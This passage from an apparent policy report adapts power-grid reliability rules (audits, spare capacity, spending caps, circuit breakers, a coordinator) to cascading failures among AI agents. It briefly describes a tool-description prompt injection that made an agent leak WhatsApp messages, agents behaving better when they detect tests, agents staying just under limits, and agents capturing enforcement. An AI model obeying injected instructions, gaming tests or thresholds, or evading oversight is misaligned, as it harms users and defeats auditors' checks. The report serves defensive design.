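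| Logs | A sample of records | Pick a real order at random, trace it back to the data behind it, and compare it with the trading partner's copy |
| Shutdown | A written procedure | Call for a stop without warning, and time how long it takes until the last action, including those of any subagents |
| Loss of a supplier | A contract with a second model provider | Cut off the main model in a test, and see whether the agents switch over, stop safely or flood the service with retries |

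The auditor would first need a complete list of the company's agents, just as grid auditors need a complete list of relays. The list of agents may be harder to get. A utility knows where its relays are because it paid contractors to install them, but an employee can set up an agent in an afternoon without telling anyone. Auditors could look for unlisted agents in payment records and in the list of accounts with access to the company's systems.

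Testing each agent alone would not be enough, because an agent that behaves well by itself may overstep in a team, as in Xu and colleagues' delegation experiments. An auditor could therefore act as a trading partner and send the agent plausible false messages, such as an urgent notice that a supplier's stock has run out. If the agent repeats the claim to its own customers or places a huge order, the auditor has found a way that a failure could spread from one agent to others.

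Auditing each company separately would miss some dangers. For example, a hundred companies could pass the test for loss of a supplier because each has a contract with a backup model provider. If 80 of them chose the same backup, they will all switch to it in the same minute when the main provider fails, and it may not have enough capacity. Each company's audit would be correct, but the problem would appear only when someone combined the results.

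### Why a certificate goes out of date

An audit describes a company as it was at the time. This is tolerable on the grid, where a relay may keep the same settings for years. A company can change an AI agent's instructions or tools every week, and its model provider may replace the model every few months, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, with a lighter check each year.

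Suppose a company makes one change a week, and each has a 2% chance of breaking something that the auditors tested. The chance that at least one of the audit's findings no longer holds is 18% after ten weeks, 65% after a year, and 96% after three years. The 2% is invented, but even at 0.5% a week the chance would be 23% after a year.

A company may not know about a change that affects how its agent behaves after an audit. A model provider can update a model without changing its name, and a trading partner can replace its agent without telling anyone. A retailer's own settings might still match what the auditors saw even though its agent now receives quite different messages.

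One remedy is to certify a configuration instead of a company. The certificate would list the exact model, instructions, tools and permissions. If any of them changed, the certificate would be invalid until the company reran a set of automated tests. A small change in the wording of the instructions might need only an hour of tests, while a new model or a tenfold increase in the spending limit might need a human auditor again.

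Continuous monitoring could cover what happens between changes. Software could count how often an agent hits its limits, tries a forbidden action or has a decision reversed by a person, and alert the auditor if the rate jumps. This would catch some outside problems, such as those caused by a partner's new agent, because the retailer's agent would behave differently even though nobody had changed it.

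A company that knows the automated tests can adjust its agent to pass them, and some models behave better when they recognize that they are being tested. Auditors would therefore need to keep some tests secret, change them often and hide a few among ordinary transactions. They would also have to make sure that the hidden tests did not disrupt real markets, for example by causing a battery shortage with a fake order.

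Following the grid programme, auditors could also assess how well a company finds its own faults. Companies' controls already find most grid violations, and WECC tracks how long companies take to notice a violation as a measure of those controls' strength. NERC has also been piloting a common method for assessing such controls. For AI agents, an auditor could measure detection time directly by secretly giving a test agent a permission it should not have and timing how long the company takes to notice. A company that finds the fault within an hour is more likely to cope with later changes than one that finds it at the next annual audit.

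## Which interoperability standards exist for AI agents?

The two main protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools such as databases and booking systems, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent hand work to another. Both are voluntary and cover how to connect in much more detail than how to stop a fault from spreading.

### One order, from request to result

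Suppose the battery retailer's ordering agent requests 500 packs from a supplier it has never dealt with. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes how the current version of A2A handles such a request, and *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) covers the tool calls made partway through.

1. The retailer's agent downloads the supplier's "agent card", a short file at a standard web address. The card lists what the supplier's agent can do, where to send requests and how to log in.
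2. The retailer's agent sends a message asking for 500 packs by Friday.
3. The supplier's agent opens a task with its own ID and marks it "submitted", then "working".
4. The supplier's agent now needs to check its stock, so it switches to MCP. Its stock server has already given it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a required input format. The agent picks the stock-checking tool and sends a call with the product code.
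5. The server checks the input, looks up the figure and returns "820 packs" under the same ID as the call.
6. The supplier's agent records the order through a second MCP call, sends the retailer a confirmation and marks the task "completed".

If the supplier's agent needs a delivery address, it can mark the task "input required" and wait. The retailer's agent can follow progress by asking repeatedly, keeping a connection open, or providing a web address for notifications. By default, the supplier's agent doesn't reply to the first message until the task ends or it needs something from the retailer. This works for a five-second answer, but Ghumare suspects it causes many timeouts on longer jobs.

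The retailer's agent sees only the card, the task's status and the result. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes this a principle, so agents can work together without revealing their plans or tools. Rival companies would probably refuse to use the protocol otherwise. But the retailer then can't tell whether the figure of 820 packs came from a database that nobody had updated since Monday.

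### Who maintains them

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Google released A2A in April 2025. Both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation started in December 2025 with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). A2A joined in August 2026, five months after its first stable version.

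The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. A November post from Model Context Protocol (2026) sets out a new schedule of two releases a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027. A group of core maintainers decides what goes into each release, and proposals that aren't ready wait for a later one. This schedule is much faster than NERC's process, but no one has to upgrade to a new release.

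The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that the protocol is used in production in several industries and supported by the cloud businesses of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. But "support" can mean very little, and the number of organizations doesn't show how many orders or payments pass between different companies' agents.

### What the protocols require

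The specifications distinguish between requirements, which software must meet to conform, and recommendations. Most of the provisions that could keep a fault from spreading are recommendations.

An MCP client can send its name and version with each request, but nobody verifies them. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns companies not to rely on them for security. A2A goes further by now letting a company sign its agent card cryptographically, so other companies can check that the card came from that company. The signature doesn't show that the agent is reliable or has permission to do anything. Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, points out that operators still have to check credentials and restrict which outside agents their own agents can reach.

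Under MCP, servers are supposed to control access to their tools, but MCP's own permission system is optional, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). A company that uses the system issues tokens that each work at only one server. A server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass them on. The company can also limit a token to certain actions, such as reading files. When an agent tries to go beyond those limits, the server refuses and should list the permissions the agent lacks. An agent working for a user should then normally request them, so the limit depends on how carefully someone reviews the request. Permission to place orders also doesn't limit their size unless the company adds a cap.

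Errors can lead to retries. For example, if an agent asks for delivery on a date that has passed, the tool returns an explanation, and the client should show it to the model so that the model can correct the date and try again. This fixes many small failures without a person's help and makes retries part of normal operation. Servers must limit the rate of calls, but the specification doesn't set the rate or cap the number of retries.

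A lost reply can be more dangerous than an error message. Since July, a client whose connection breaks has had to send its request again under a new ID, according to the change list from Model Context Protocol (2026). The server must treat the break as a cancellation, but it may already have done the work. Suppose the supplier's agent sends a call to record the retailer's order for 500 packs, and the connection drops after the server records the order but before its reply arrives. The agent sends the call again, and the server records another 500. An agent that follows the specification can therefore still double an order, an error much like the data fault in the battery story.

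The usual remedy is an order number that stays the same on every retry, so the server can recognise the duplicate. Companies can add one, but MCP doesn't require it. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a report on the previous version, warned that the protocol doesn't ensure that repeating a request is harmless.

Both protocols have some rules on waiting. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends a time limit on every request, including a maximum that applies even when the server keeps reporting progress. A client can cancel a request, but the server may ignore the cancellation if it has already finished the request or can't stop it. In A2A, an agent that sends a progress notification should stop waiting for a response after 10 to 30 seconds and retry at increasing intervals, but these rules don't cover the job itself. The receiver should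 expect duplicate notifications.

MCP recommends that clients log tool calls. It also lets a request carry a trace ID, a number that follows a job from one system to the next. If the retailer, the supplier and the haulier all passed on the same ID, an investigator could search their logs for it and reconstruct an order's path even if their clocks were out of sync. But the ID is optional, and the NSA found that many implementations keep no logs or only minimal ones. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* relies mainly on the monitoring and security systems a company already has. Diagrid's *Making agent to agent A2A communication secure and reliable with Dapr* lists retries, timeouts and circuit breakers among the features a company has to add around A2A, though Diagrid is promoting a product for that purpose.

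Companies have an immediate reason to follow the formatting rules, because a wrongly formatted message makes the exchange fail and somebody has to fix it that day. A supplier's missing rate limit causes no trouble until thousands of agents call at once. Test software can check compatibility, and Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released* describes a kit that does this for versions of A2A in several programming languages. But a server that passes such a test could still collapse under a flood of retries.

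### Official standards work

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work:

- helping industry develop standards and promoting US leadership in international standards bodies;
- supporting open-source protocols for agents;
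- research on agent security and identity.

NIST presents the initiative mainly as a way to increase confidence in agents and avoid a fragmented market. None of its three lines of work directly addresses failures that spread between companies. In the announcement, NIST promised guidelines and other results "in the months ahead" but gave no date for an interoperability standard.

In a related but more specific NIST project, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. They ask, for example, how to limit an agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and how to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. The comment period ended on 2 April 2026, and NIST plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples.

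The draft initially excludes outside agents from untrusted sources. This is a sensible start, because a company has more control over its own agents. But the battery supplier has to deal with a retailer's agent that it can't inspect, so the first guide may not help much with cascades between companies.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) developed much of the technology behind MCP's permission system. Two parts of that system, OAuth 2.1 and a method for identifying client software, were still IETF drafts when MCP's July version came out. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, doesn't cover how agents exchange messages.

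In April, the NSA, Australia's cyber agency and others published general guidance on adopting agents, a month before the NSA released its own report on MCP (NSA, 2026).

#### Voluntary, up to a point

These protocols and guidelines aren't legally binding by themselves, but a company may have little choice if its customers or a large platform insist on one. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside other companies' apps. An app maker that wants Celia to use its agent presumably has to support A2A. A large retailer could also require a protocol in its supplier contracts, and a government could require contractors to follow NIST's guidance.

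Private rules can push companies to adopt a standard, as payment cards show. Andrew Shikiar, who runs an industry group that writes login standards, compares agents to cards in *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (World Economic Forum, 2026). The US industry adopted chip cards only after years of heavy fraud. The card networks used their own rules to drive the change, and from October 2015 a shop or bank that had not switched to chips generally had to bear the cost of counterfeit fraud. A payment network could similarly make a shop liable for an agent's purchases if the shop had not checked the agent's authority.

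### Which failures would the protocols stop?

The protocols do most about excess authority and floods of requests, and least about agents that copy or react to each other:

| How the failure spreads | What the protocols offer | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| An agent takes a false output as fact | Format checks catch missing or malformed data | A wrong number in the right format |
| An agent passes on a malicious instruction | MCP servers must clean their outputs, and clients should check them | An instruction hidden in ordinary language |
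| Agents copy a bad practice | Nothing specific | Almost everything |
| Retries flood a shared service | MCP servers must limit calls, and A2A notifications should retry at growing intervals | A flood at any company that sets its limit too high |
| An agent misuses delegated authority | Tokens limited to one server and certain actions | Actions the token allows but the user did not want |
| Agents react to each other's strategies | Nothing specific | Price spirals, which need no messages between the agents |
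| Agents share a flaw | Easier switching to another supplier | Flaws in the protocol or in common software for it |

The NSA's advice would cover some of the gaps. It recommends that companies treat every agent's output as untrusted input to the next agent, and give messages an expiry time and replay protection. The retailer's doubled order would still pass these checks if it was authentic, recent and within the agent's authority. To stop it, the supplier would need a rule about the order itself, such as asking a person to confirm any order twice the usual size.

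### Does connecting agents make them safer?

Common protocols save a lot of work. If 20 retailers each dealt with the same 30 suppliers, they could need 600 custom connections, each with its own bugs and log format. With a common protocol, each of the 50 companies builds one interface. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) notes that a common protocol also makes it easier to choose providers on cost or performance.

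Easier switching between suppliers could also help contain failures. If replacing a supplier takes three months of programming, a retailer will probably keep dealing with one whose agent has started to misbehave, but if it takes an hour, the retailer can disconnect the supplier before investigating. Common formats also let one monitoring tool follow a job through many companies, and a correction to shared software can protect every company that installs it. Without common formats, an enforcer would struggle even to compare two companies' records.

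Most of these benefits are still potential. To get them, companies have to turn on tracing, keep the logs and test a second supplier before an emergency. I haven't seen a measurement of whether companies using MCP or A2A recover from failures faster than those with custom connections.

The argument against a common protocol also relies on the fact that it makes connections easier to add. Suppose an agent passes its mistakes to five partners and each acts on 16% of them. Then λ, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, is 0.8, and the average cascade involves five companies. If a common protocol leads every company to add a sixth partner, λ rises to 0.96 and the average cascade involves 25. This assumes that the new partner receives the whole mistake, as it would with a wrong price, rather than a share of an order split among the partners. Niu and colleagues' experiment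 with extra links showed the same pattern on a small scale.

A new connection can also make existing ones less safe. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious MCP server, which had no direct link to each other. The malicious server's description of its tool contained instructions that made the agent hand over the user's WhatsApp messages. These instructions were harmless at installation and changed after the second use, so a user who checked them at installation would have found nothing wrong.

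Shared software can spread a flaw even further. In 2025, researchers disclosed a weakness in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, that let attackers run their own code on the machine using it. An update fixed it, and the NSA doesn't report a mass attack. But a similar flaw in software that thousands of companies use to run their agents could disable those agents at the same time. Custom connections probably have more flaws, but each one would usually affect only a few companies.

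Neither side has good evidence from real markets. But a company gets the new connections as soon as it adopts a protocol, while most of the protection takes extra work. So I think interoperability is more likely to increase the risk of cascades at first, even if it makes them easier to control later.

#### If a law required it

A government might want to require interoperability for other reasons, such as stopping a dominant platform from shutting out rivals' agents. Requiring it without reliability rules would be risky. On the US grid, competition weakened the voluntary reliability rules years before enforceable ones replaced them.

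A mandate to connect agents would need at least verified identities, limits on what a receiving agent accepts, protection against duplicate orders, and trace records that companies have to keep. Several independently written versions of the protocol software would also help, so that one bug could not affect everyone.

Companies would also need a right to disconnect an agent that floods them with requests or exceeds its authority. Otherwise the mandate could force them to keep open a link through which a failure is spreading. But a dominant platform could abuse that right by calling a competitor's agent unsafe. A rule could allow immediate disconnection but require the company to give its reasons and the logs to a neutral reviewer within a day or two.

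## What would a reliability standard for AI agents require?

Seven of the grid's requirements could plausibly be adapted for AI agents, though some carry over much better than others. Limits that ordinary software can enforce around an agent, such as a spending cap, are the easiest to copy, while rules that depend on predicting what an agent will do are the hardest. Nobody has yet written a reliability standard for AI agents, so most of the agent rules below are sketches with invented numbers.

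### Registration above a size threshold

NERC's standards bind only registered companies, and the size at which a company must register is a matter of judgement, even when everyone agrees to measure size in megawatts. NERC settled on 50 MW for data centres, but Texas RE notes that the Texas grid operator already uses 75 MW and applies it to factories too.

A standard could decide which companies must register by how much money their AI agents can commit in a day without a person's approval. This is a better measure than the number of agents, because a company can do the same job with one agent or fifty. The figure comes from the settings, so, like a power plant's rated capacity in megawatts, it is available before anything goes wrong. If the threshold were $1 million a day, a battery retailer with 40 agents that can each spend $50,000 a day would have to register, and a florist whose agent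 can spend $500 would not. An auditor could check a company's figure by adding up the limits in its payment system.

Like data centres just under 50 MW, small agents can together do as much harm as a large one. If 10,000 florists use the same ordering service, their agents can commit a total of $5 million a day. The standard could cover this case by registering the company that hosts the service.

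Registration also helps only if a trading partner can find out whose agent it is dealing with. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose "identity binding", which links an agent or its actions to a person or company that the law can hold responsible. They compare it to a car's licence plate. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only for a legal claim. They also warn that attackers could steal agents' IDs or use leaked ones to pick targets.

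### Surviving the loss of a supplier

An agent version of the N-1 rule would require a company to keep its essential services running after losing any one agent, model or cloud provider.

Suppose the battery retailer runs five ordering agents. Each can process 240 orders a minute, and when one fails, the other four share its orders. Those four can process 960 orders a minute in total, so for the system to handle one failure, each of the five can normally carry at most 192.

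This limit is too high if programs resend orders that the failed agent had already recorded. If every order sent to the failed agent is submitted twice, its share becomes 2L, the total becomes 6L, and L can be at most 160.

A shared model lowers the limit much further. If three of the five agents run on one model and it fails, the other two can process only 480 orders a minute, so L can be at most 96 even without duplicates.

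| What the company prepares for | Highest safe load per agent | Capacity left unused |
|---|---|---|
| Losing one agent | 192 | 20% |
| Losing one agent, with every order sent to it submitted twice | 160 | 33% |
| Losing a model that three agents share | 96 | 60% |

A retailer whose agents each handle 150 orders a minute would pass a test that switched off any one of them, even with duplicate orders. But if the shared model failed, 750 orders a minute would reach two agents that can together process only 480, and the backlog would grow by 270 orders a minute.

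Two fairly cheap changes would raise these limits. If each order keeps the same number when a program resends it, the agents can discard duplicates, and the limit of 160 rises to 192. If the retailer spreads its agents so that no model serves more than two of them, the worst loss leaves capacity for 720 orders a minute, and the limit of 96 rises to 144. The case for the second change rests mainly on experiments like the one by Bhardwaj and colleagues, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that evidence of such shared failures in deployed systems is still limited.

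An auditor could test the requirement by cutting off access to the model while copies of the agents process a recording of the company's busiest hour, because a test under light load would prove little.

Companies would object to the cost of leaving 60% of their capacity unused. Renting agent capacity at short notice is easier than building a power line, but every company that loses the same model will try to rent at once. *Looking Forward* suggests adaptive redundancy, which means adding backups when risk is high and removing them when it is low. A standard could also let most companies stop safely instead of carrying on. A retailer can usually hold its orders for an hour, but a hospital pharmacy may not be able to.

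Backups can also improve reliability less than expected. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read web pages and list the official hazard warnings for nine chemicals. For chemicals with several warnings, the best model made no mistakes in 70 runs, the weakest made 30, and a majority vote of the three made one. Voting therefore protected against the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one. The researchers also calculated that if the voting program failed on 5% of tasks, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model. The sample is tiny, but any program that combines agents or switches between them can fail, so a test should include that failure.

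### Safe behaviour under disturbance

The grid's ride-through standard is meant to stop power plants from disconnecting too readily. An agent can cause harm by dropping out halfway through a deal or by overreacting, as the battery buyers did. A ride-through rule for agents could apply when a partner's data is late, contradictory or far outside its normal range. The agent would have to keep its existing commitments, place no order larger than usual, and ask a person before doing anything it could not undo.

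An auditor could test this by deliberately corrupting or delaying messages, a method called fault injection. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment that did so across 29,000 runs of agent teams. Teams without a hierarchy still completed 53% of their tasks, compared with about 3% for chains and hierarchies, because the information could reach its destination another way. In 21% of failures, there was no immediate sign that anything was wrong, so an auditor has to compare the final result with the correct one, not just watch for error messages.

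Staying connected is sometimes the wrong response. If a hacker controls the partner's agent, it is safest to cut the link immediately. The grid's rule avoids most of this problem by stating how far the voltage or frequency may stray, and for how long, before a plant may disconnect. Nobody has worked out the equivalent for messages between agents. A first standard could cover only what is easy to measure, such as delays, error rates and sudden price changes, and leave out whether a message is true.

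### Limits on retries and spending

Grid operators have to keep the power on each line within the line's rating. An agent's rating could include its largest single order, its total spending per day and the number of times it may retry. A limit on a company's total retries is probably more useful than a limit on each request. The payment service that can handle 1,000 requests a minute normally gets 800. If retries can never exceed 10% of normal traffic, it gets at most 880, so it recovers as soon as the original fault is over.

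*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases, across 21 software frameworks, of agents that overran their budgets. In a typical retry loop, each attempt costs a few cents, and the total can reach thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The cases come from public bug reports, so they can't show how common the problem is. But the agents' owners paid these bills, so companies failed to cap spending even when the losses were their own. They have less reason to cap orders that mainly harm others.

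Spending caps often fail when an agent delegates. Suppose an agent with $100 left starts five subagents at once. Each checks the balance, sees $100 and spends $40, so together they spend $200. Khan found 11 incidents of this kind and reproduced the fault in a test. The careless program overspent in all 30 runs, while three more careful designs never did. A standard should therefore require an agent to divide its budget before it delegates. An auditor would have to test this by starting several subagents at once, because a test with one agent would not reveal the fault. To test the retry limit, the auditor could connect the agent to a tool that always fails and count the calls.

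A fixed cap can also block an urgent purchase, such as a hospital's order for ventilators in an epidemic. *SPOQ* (2026), a paper on teams of coding agents, recommends a warning at 80% of the budget, a slowdown at 90% and a halt at 100%, which gives a person time to step in. The standard could let a named manager raise the cap and require them to record the reason. This works only if managers don't approve every request out of habit.

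### Automatic disconnection

Relays and load shedding act on the grid without waiting for an operator. A circuit breaker for agents would similarly halt or disconnect an activity when it crossed a set limit. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes breakers that respond in stages. A jump in transactions between agents might first trigger higher fees or a lower rate limit for the fastest agents. In the worst case, the system would pause all but essential activity until someone identified the problem. The paper mainly addresses the possibility that many limited agents could together become as capable as a general AI, but the same breakers could contain an ordinary cascading failure.

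Agents are easier to disconnect if their traffic is separate from everyone else's. Chan and colleagues propose "agent channels" that would separate it. If malicious instructions started to spread among agents, a booking service could close its agent channel and leave its website open to people. Agents might use the channel willingly if it were faster or had higher limits. But Chan and colleagues note that agents may soon be able to use ordinary websites just as well, so there may be little time to establish these channels.

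A breaker also has to stop the tasks an agent has passed to other agents. An auditor should test the restart as well as the stop, because a thousand agents reconnecting in the same second could trip the breaker again.

Badly set breakers can spread a failure, as the relays did in the 2003 blackout. Suppose four suppliers each receive 100 orders a minute and have breakers that trip at 120. One breaker trips by mistake, and that supplier's orders move to the other three. Each now receives about 133 orders a minute, so their breakers trip too. If the first breaker had slowed the orders instead of cutting them off, the other suppliers might have stayed below 120.

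Boundaries can also be planned in advance. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked markets in which agents trade with each other. The sandbox's permeability is how easily trouble can pass between it and the human economy. The paper suggests giving agents their own currency and overseeing its exchange for ordinary money. In a crash, closing the exchange could keep trouble from spreading, much as Québec's direct-current links kept out the power swings of 2003. But Tomašev and colleagues expect a highly permeable economy to emerge unless people agree to build a different one. The battery agents already pay for real batteries in dollars.

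### What halts have done in stock markets

Financial markets are the closest precedent, because their fast automated traders already operate under binding limits. After the 2010 flash crash, US regulators adopted two kinds of rules relevant to AI agents.

The first was the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. It requires brokers to check every order automatically before it reaches an exchange. The checks must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size. The SEC let each broker set its own thresholds.

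The rule did not prevent heavy losses at Knight Capital, a large trading firm. On 1 August 2012, its faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million the following year. One of the accounts involved had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. An auditor of agents should therefore try to exceed a spending limit, not just confirm that one exists.

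The second kind of rule halts trading. The current US thresholds took effect in stages from 2013:

| Rule | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Limit up, limit down, for a large company's shares | 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes, for most of the day | Trades can't take place outside the band. If the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. |
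| Market-wide circuit breaker, first two levels | The S&P 500 index falls 7%, then 13%, from the previous day's close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes each time, except late in the day. |
| Market-wide circuit breaker, third level | A fall of 20% | Trading ends for the day. |

Halts can calm a market by giving people time to check whether the news justifies the price. During the flash crash, an automatic five-second pause in trading of the main S&P 500 futures contract was enough for its price to stop falling and start to recover. But traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being trapped, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect, and the finance professor Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model how it could make prices more volatile.

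China's stock market in January 2016 looks like an example of this. A new rule paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On both 4 and 7 January, the market fell 5%, reopened after the pause and soon hit the 7% limit. The regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. The thresholds were so close together that traders had good reason to sell quickly after the first pause.

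The American circuit breakers, whose thresholds are further apart, tripped on four days in March 2020. An industry working group later concluded that the halts had calmed the market as intended. The index closed down by more than the 7% threshold on three of those days, including a 12% fall on 16 March, but nobody can know how far it would have fallen without the halts. Overall, the evidence suggests that a short pause can help and that badly spaced thresholds can do harm.

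Pre-trade checks would also work well for agents, because each company can run them on its own orders. Trading halts depend on an exchange that can monitor and stop every trade. An online marketplace could halt trading by the agents that use it, but nobody can halt the battery market as a whole.

### Shared status data and a coordinator

The grid's reliability coordinators can demand data from power companies on the state of their lines and generators. A coordinator for agents would need much less data than an investigator does after a failure. Each company could report once a minute which models its agents use, how close they are to their limits, how many requests are failing and whether any breaker has tripped. The coordinator could then see, for example, that 60 companies had switched to the same backup. An auditor could test the feed by stopping an agent without warning and timing how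 long the change takes to appear.

Companies would worry about confidentiality, although the feed would not need to contain prices or customers' names. False data is probably the greater danger. Chan and colleagues recall that in 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally sent out wrong routing information and took the site down worldwide. Other networks accepted the information because the internet's routing system lets any network claim a route without proof. Networks have been slow to adopt a secure version, so it would be much easier to build checks into a status feed from the start.

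A grid coordinator can also give orders, which a power company must obey unless it physically can't or doing so would be unsafe, damage equipment or break the law. A coordinator for AI agents could have a short list of orders to give companies: slow requests to an overloaded service, stop using a faulty version of a model, switch to a backup, or restart at a given time. It would have no say over prices or whom a company trades with. Regular drills could measure how quickly companies carry out a genuine order and whether they reject a forged one.

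Giving one body this much power is the most contentious of the seven requirements. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful companies, or the agents themselves, could capture central enforcement and disable it or turn it into a weapon. A mistaken order could also cause a common-mode failure. If the coordinator told every company to switch from a healthy model to a smaller one, the smaller one would collapse. Orders that expire after an hour unless the coordinator renews them would limit the damage. A coordinator would also be too slow for failures as fast as Spain's 2025 blackout.

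### Where the comparison is weakest

#### Agents adapt

An AI agent may change its behaviour because of a limit, unlike the current in a power line, which follows known laws and is the same whether or not anyone has set a limit. For example, an agent that can't place an order above $5,000 may place ten orders of $4,900. *Distributional AGI Safety* predicts that advanced agents will stay just below any fixed threshold, and recommends that monitors use hidden thresholds that change.

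Hiding thresholds prevents companies from coordinating them, and poorly coordinated settings made the 2003 blackout worse. A compromise would be to share the thresholds with the coordinator but not with the agents.

The best reply to the objection is that an agent's adaptation doesn't matter if the limit covers its total effect. A cap of $20,000 a day holds however the agent divides its orders, if software outside its control enforces the cap. The caps, the retry limits and the spare capacity calculations therefore still work. The objection weakens the disturbance rule most, because an agent that behaves well in a test may behave differently afterwards.

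#### Agents appear in seconds

A registry of AI agents could not keep up with new ones, because one agent can create a hundred more in a minute, whereas a power plant takes years to build.

But it could keep up with the companies, which change much more slowly. *Distributional AGI Safety* would extend an owner's verified identity to every agent that the owner's agents create. Governments could go further and make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents, an option that *Virtual Agent Economies* mentions. Such a ban would be harsh on individuals who run an agent at home.

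*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how to trace an agent to its user without registering the agent first. An investigator puts a distinctive piece of text (a canary) where the agent will read it. The company that supplies the agent can search its records for the canary and identify the user. The paper reports that detection is almost perfect when the user isn't trying to hide, and that a subtler canary still works against users who are. The method needs a supplier with records to search, so it would not work for a model that somebody runs on a private computer.

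Registration can still work if it applies to companies. Only registered companies would receive status data and the coordinator's orders, so whoever receives an agent's requests has to provide the rest of the protection. For example, a supplier can set a low limit for any agent whose owner it can't identify.

#### Nobody can calculate a safe limit for behaviour

Engineers can calculate that each of the four lines may carry 75 MW. No similar calculation gives the number of decisions an agent can safely make alone. Suppose a job passes through four agents, each of which does its part correctly 75% of the time. If their failures are independent, the job succeeds 32% of the time (0.75⁴). If they always fail on the same jobs, it succeeds 75% of the time. If no two agents ever fail on the same job, the four failure rates of 25% add up to 100%, and the job never succeeds. So the reliability of each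 agent alone doesn't determine the reliability of the whole job.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often the agents in a four-stage chain succeeded together. More of these joint measurements raised the success rate they could certify from about 25% to 41%, which is still lower than any grid operator would accept. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points to a similar gap in security, where a method that protects a single agent loses its guarantee if that agent calls another as a tool.

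A standard can avoid much of the problem by limiting what an agent can do instead of predicting what it will do. Pan and colleagues advise specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting its authority as if it were untrusted software. *Assured autonomy* argues that an instruction in a prompt is not an enforceable limit. It proposes giving an agent more freedom only when each safeguard has a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance and a person responsible for the next step.

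The limits on spending, retries and permissions all pass this test. A rule that an agent must "behave safely" during a disturbance passes only if the standard lists the actions that count as safe. Caps would not stop the many harmful actions that fall within an agent's authority, such as ordering the wrong medicine for a hospital at a normal price.

#### Some faults are attacks

The N-1 rule offers little protection against an attacker, who may take out several components and will pick the most damaging ones. In the five-agent example, the attacker would target the model that three agents share, so a load of 192 orders per agent would be unsafe and the limit of 96 would apply. Attacks can also spread from agent to agent. In an experiment cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, malicious content in shared files reached 60% to 80% of agents within eight handoffs.

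Power engineers also study attacks, using "N-k" models in which an imagined attacker chooses the k components whose loss would do the most damage. *A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures* (Chio, Sundar and colleagues, 2026) adds the further failures that those losses set off, since protective equipment can spread the damage before operators can respond. A company could use the same method on its agents by listing its models, cloud services and main partners, then testing the loss of each pair to find the worst. The list is short enough for this to be practical, since ten suppliers form only 45 pairs.

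Attackers could also use the standard's defences against the companies it protects. If a supplier normally gets 100 orders a minute and its breaker trips above 120, an attacker needs only 21 fake orders a minute to cut it off from its customers. A forged instruction from the coordinator could disconnect a whole industry. Automatic disconnection and the coordinator's powers are therefore safe only if companies can verify who sent each message. A breaker should also slow or reject unverified traffic first, and shut out known customers only as a last resort. Spending caps and spare capacity need less protection of this kind, because they limit the damage whether the cause is a mistake or an attack.

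## Who would write and enforce the rules?

Three kinds of institution could write and enforce the rules: a government agency, a supervised self-regulatory organization like NERC, or private certifiers whose approval lowers a company's legal liability or insurance costs. US politicians and AI companies argued about all three in 2026, but neither Congress nor the White House appears to have set up a regulator by early December. Most of the plans would bind only the developers of the largest AI models, so they would not cover the retailer, the supplier and the haulier in the battery story.

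### Three options

| | Government agency | Supervised self-regulatory organization | Private certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Officials | The industry and independent board members, with an agency's approval | Certifiers or insurers, sometimes above a government minimum |
| Who has to take part | Every company the law names | Every company the law names | Usually only volunteers |
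| What a violation costs | Fines and orders to stop | Fines and suspension, with a right of appeal | The certificate, and the legal protection or insurance that came with it |

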